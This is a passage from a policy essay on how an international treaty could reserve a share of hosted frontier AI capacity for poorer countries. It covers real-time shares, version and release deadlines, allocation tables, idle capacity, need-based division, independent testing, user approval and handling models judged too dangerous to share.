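A country cannot stockpile hosted access to AI, because unused computing capacity can't be saved for later. A promise of an annual or even a daily quantity would therefore be weak. A state entitled to an average of 10 units of capacity could receive 20 units for twelve hours overnight and none during the day, which would meet the daily total but leave its hospitals without service during opening hours. Under a real-time share, the developer must provide the agreed percentage of capacity at all times.

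Time differences would make reserving capacity less costly for some developers. When it is 2 pm in Nairobi, it is early morning in New York, so a developer whose busiest period is the American working day could serve Kenyan users for much of their own working day, when its chips are in less demand. Users in Latin America would compete more directly with American customers because their working hours overlap.

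If a breakdown cut the developer's capacity, a percentage share would shrink in proportion, as a percentage share of vaccine output would. But if the developer failed to provide the reserved capacity through its own fault, it should make up the shortfall at busy times. Otherwise it could replace capacity missed in the morning with capacity at midnight, when there is little demand for it.

Article 12's share begins with a pandemic emergency, whereas hospitals may need AI every day. Reserving 20 per cent permanently would be expensive for developers. The treaty could instead reserve 5 per cent permanently, so that recipients could build and test their services, and raise the share to 20 per cent in a shortage. The trigger for the increase should be something outsiders can observe, such as a developer refusing new customers or lowering usage limits on existing plans. OpenAI did both in the autumn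 of 2026, which would have triggered the increase without a dispute over whether there was a shortage.

### Model version and release date

A developer could deliver all the reserved capacity on time but still give recipients an older model. The European cybersecurity agency, for example, received Mythos 5 when Anthropic already had version 5.1. The clause therefore has to require the developer to provide the same version that customers in the host state can use, with the same tools, speed and reasoning settings.

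Tools matter because a company can withhold them while supplying the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced always-on agents called dots in September 2026 but did not yet offer them to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. Companies sometimes delay European launches because of local regulation. An access clause should excuse delays caused by the recipient's own law, but require the developer to name the law.

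The deadline for giving recipients access should run from the day the first paying customer in the host state gets the model. If it ran from the general release, a developer could serve selected domestic companies for months before the countdown began. Astra went from its first business customers to ordinary subscribers in about a week, and GPT-5.6 went from selected partners to the public in 13 days. The European agency waited about three months for Mythos 5. These cases suggest a 30-day limit, which would have allowed OpenAI's staged releases but not the three-month delay.

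New versions can also use up a recipient's share faster. According to Osmonbekov, Astra uses up customers' allowances faster than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a recipient required to switch to Astra might complete fewer tasks with the same share. Recipients should be free to use a model that uses less of their share for simple work and keep the newest for difficult tasks.

They also need protection when a developer retires an old model. A hospital that has spent six months testing a service on one version cannot safely switch overnight. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 group of rich democracies for enforceable guarantees of access to AI, including binding access rights and "continuity clauses", but do not specify periods or quantities. A year's notice before a developer withdraws a version would be a reasonable start, with an exception for serious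 safety flaws.

### Dividing 20 units among three states

Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity at peak and reserves 20 for three states. State A has 100 million people, B has 20 million and C has 5 million. The table shows their shares under three rules.

| State | By population | Equal shares | 2 units each, the rest by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 million | 16 | 6.67 | 13.2 |
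| B, 20 million | 3.2 | 6.67 | 4.24 |
| C, 5 million | 0.8 | 6.67 | 2.56 |

Dividing capacity by population gives every country 0.16 units per million people. Giving every government the same share would provide each person in C with 20 times as much capacity as each person in A. Small states might still win equal shares in a negotiation where every government has one vote.

C also objects to the population rule on practical grounds, because some services need a minimum amount of capacity however small the country is. If a national team that defends computer networks needs 1.5 units to work properly, C's 0.8 units would not be enough. Giving every state 2 units before dividing the rest would solve this and would reduce A's share by less than a fifth. But each new small member would also receive 2 units, so a treaty with many tiny states would need a lower minimum or a service shared by several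 of them.

### Idle capacity

Now suppose the states divide the capacity by population, but A can use only 8 of its 16 units. The other 8 could go back to the developer or be divided between B and C, again by population.

| | A | B | C | Developer's other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Idle units returned to the developer | 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 88 |
| Idle units passed to B and C | 8 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 80 |

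Returning the idle units avoids waste, but it reduces the reserved share from 20 per cent to 12. It also gives the developer a reason to make A's access difficult through slow approvals or poor technical support, because the developer can sell whatever A does not use.

Passing the units on removes that temptation and triples the capacity of B and C. However, B and C may not have enough work ready to use it all, and they cannot rely on the extra units because A may want them back. The extra capacity would suit jobs that can stop and restart, such as translating textbooks or checking old software for flaws, but would be a poor basis for a new emergency service.

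The best rule is probably to offer idle units to the other states first and let the developer sell any they don't take, provided it can return the capacity within a minute or so. The developer should pay part of the proceeds into a fund for improving access in A. If units sold for $1,000 an hour each, selling eight of them for four peak hours a day would bring in $32,000 a day, or nearly $12 million a year. Half of that would pay for a useful number of internet connections.

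A should also keep its right to 16 units. If the treaty based next year's share on this year's use, A would drop to 8 units and might not have enough capacity when its clinics were ready to use it.

### Need, and the ability to use a share

Population is a crude measure of need, and COVAX's early allocations showed the harm in ignoring what countries already had. Suppose 70 million people in A, 5 million in B and none in C already have a good AI service through an employer, a school or a government contract. That leaves 30 million, 15 million and 5 million people without one. Dividing the 20 units in proportion to these numbers gives A 12 units, B 6 and C 2.

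This is fairer than the plain population rule but easier to manipulate. A government could understate its existing contracts to get a larger share, and a developer can check only its own contracts. A country that negotiated a good contract for itself would also lose part of its share, which might discourage it from trying. A treaty could reduce this effect by subtracting only half of the people who already have a service.

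Need can change within hours, too. If an attack shut down B's electricity grid, its engineers might want many times their normal capacity. The treaty could reserve 2 of the 20 units for emergencies and specify who may release them. Other states could use those units in ordinary times if they accept that they might lose them without notice.

The countries in greatest need may also be the least able to use their share. Hosted access needs far less local electricity than a data centre because the chips are abroad, but users still need working devices and a reliable connection. A clinic that loses power for four hours of an eight-hour day can use at most half of its capacity. Skilled staff are also scarce. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. They point out that having a lot of one resource is of limited value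 without the others.

The treaty should set each state's share of capacity by need and fund electricity, connections and training separately. Giving capacity to whoever can use it most easily would favour the richer states and the cities within them. Dennis and colleagues think donors could begin funding basic digital infrastructure at once, because it is promising and low-risk.

*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes an organisation modelled on Gavi. It would pool countries' demand for computing power, ask each country to pay more as its economy grew, and open regional hubs that also trained people. The draft focuses mainly on building new models and cites a cost of $70 million for three months of training. Reserving a share of a hosted model's capacity for recipients would spare them that expense, though it would not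 give them a model of their own. The regional hubs would be useful whether countries built their own models or used hosted ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, also links access to countries' readiness. Its *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025), by Adan and colleagues, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety" and outlines what states need to have in place first. The group's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which summarises a workshop held before India's 2026 AI summit, suggests that India could use its public supercomputers to give partner countries credits for computing time, host models in several languages, and train officials and developers. It also recommends that countries form partnerships around a shared need, such as computing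 power, skills or a more reliable electricity grid, instead of dividing into North and South.

India could reserve time on its own supercomputers without asking an American company or government to agree. But the machines could run only open models or ones whose owners had consented, so this would complement a share of frontier capacity rather than replace it. The workshop's recommendations do not include a percentage or a rule for dividing the computing time.

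In September 2026 the Oxford group turned to larger economies with *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. The G20 is a more promising forum for a reserved share than the G7, to which Bioni and colleagues addressed their proposal. The G20's members include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and large potential recipients such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. Most of the poorest countries have no seat of their own, although the African Union is a member. The G20 also cannot pass binding law, so its members would still have to put any promise into a treaty.

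### Testing models and approving users

A state entitled to 16 units of capacity cannot use them if the developer refuses to approve its users. Rules on who tests the models and who may use them therefore belong in the same part of the treaty as the division of capacity.

Developers test their own models before release, and the American and British governments have tested some of them too. Under a treaty, both the recipients and the host state would need to trust the testers. Ho and colleagues propose one international body to set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, and another to spread access. Separating them makes sense because an organisation judged by how much AI it delivers would be under pressure to pass unsafe models.

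The international testers should get each model at the same time as the host government. If they waited until the domestic release, every recipient would get the model late, even when the tests found nothing wrong. The treaty should also give the testers a deadline, perhaps the same 30 days that it allows for release to recipients. If the testers missed it, recipients would get the model with the safeguards that applied to domestic customers.

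Recipients should need to pass only the normal account checks to use models on sale to the public. For restricted models, each state could nominate users, such as its central bank or the operator of its power grid, and the treaty body would check that they meet published security standards. The developer could object within ten days but would have to give reasons. Ho and colleagues note that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable regulation, partly because they fear misuse and theft. With published standards, those countries could at least see what they had to fix.

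Approval also affects how the treaty should treat idle capacity. If A's 8 units are idle because its clinics have no electricity, the developer has met its obligation and may reasonably sell any units the other states don't take. If they are idle because the developer has not answered A's applications, the treaty should count them as undelivered. The developer would then owe A the missing capacity and gain nothing by delaying.

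Recipient governments should not have sole control over the list of users. The Oxford workshop lists disinformation campaigns and surveillance using faces or fingerprints among the harms that fall heavily on developing countries, and a government could use its share for both. It could also refuse access to a university that criticised it. The treaty could let universities, hospitals and charities apply directly to the treaty body for a small part of their country's capacity. It would have to settle in advance who is liable for misuse, because liability kept most vaccines out of COVAX's humanitarian reserve.

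### Models too dangerous to share

Testers may conclude that a model would give attackers too much help. If the developer then withholds it from every customer, the 20 per cent share entitles recipients to nothing, but they are no worse off than other customers. The developer might still use the model internally to write software or design its successor. Recipients could complain about that advantage, but a treaty that tried to share it would be regulating the company's research, which few host states would accept.

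The harder case is a model that the developer supplies to selected organisations at home but not abroad. The treaty could require a substitute, often a version with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5 is of Mythos 5. If the safeguards block work that defenders need, the developer could use the restricted model on their behalf. A power company in A would submit its software, and the developer's staff would search it for flaws and send back a list of repairs, without giving the company access to the model. But the company would have to show its code to a foreign firm, which some governments would forbid. The remaining option is extra capacity on the next-best model, which helps little if only the strongest one can find the flaw.

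Any refusal should be temporary, because other developers will eventually build something similar. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that pace, a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2026 could be matched for about $100 million in 2028, possibly by a developer with weaker safeguards. Recipients would need to repair their most important software before then. The treaty could require the testers to review each refusal every 60 days and report progress on those repairs.
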